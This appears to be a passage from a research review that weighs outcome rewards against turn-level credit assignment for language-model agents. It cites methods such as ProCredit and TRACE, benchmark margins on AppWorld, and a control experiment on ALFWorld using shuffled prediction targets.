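*Beyond Pipelines* (2025) argues for outcome rewards because they take few resources, are reliable, and avoid subjective judgements about individual steps. Human labels for steps are expensive, but some newer methods don't need them. Kim and Yun already had to run Lean to check each proof, so the tactic scores added almost no computation. TACO needs two short additional answers, and ProCredit has to rerun the acceptance checks after every turn. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to turns without training a separate critic, and a method described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) derives credit from changes in the model's probabilities.

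The benefit may shrink as models improve, because a stronger model succeeds more often and so already has more to learn from the outcome reward. On AppWorld's standard test, ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method was 4.1 points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.2 for the largest. On a harder test that included unfamiliar applications, the leads were 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points. Each result averages three training runs, and the variation between runs was often larger than the smaller leads.

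Wang's experiments also show why an improvement over ordinary training may not be enough to justify a process signal. Training the models to predict observations through a separate objective, instead of a reward, improved their performance on ALFWorld. But shuffled or random prediction targets improved it at least as much, so the information in the targets did not explain the gain.
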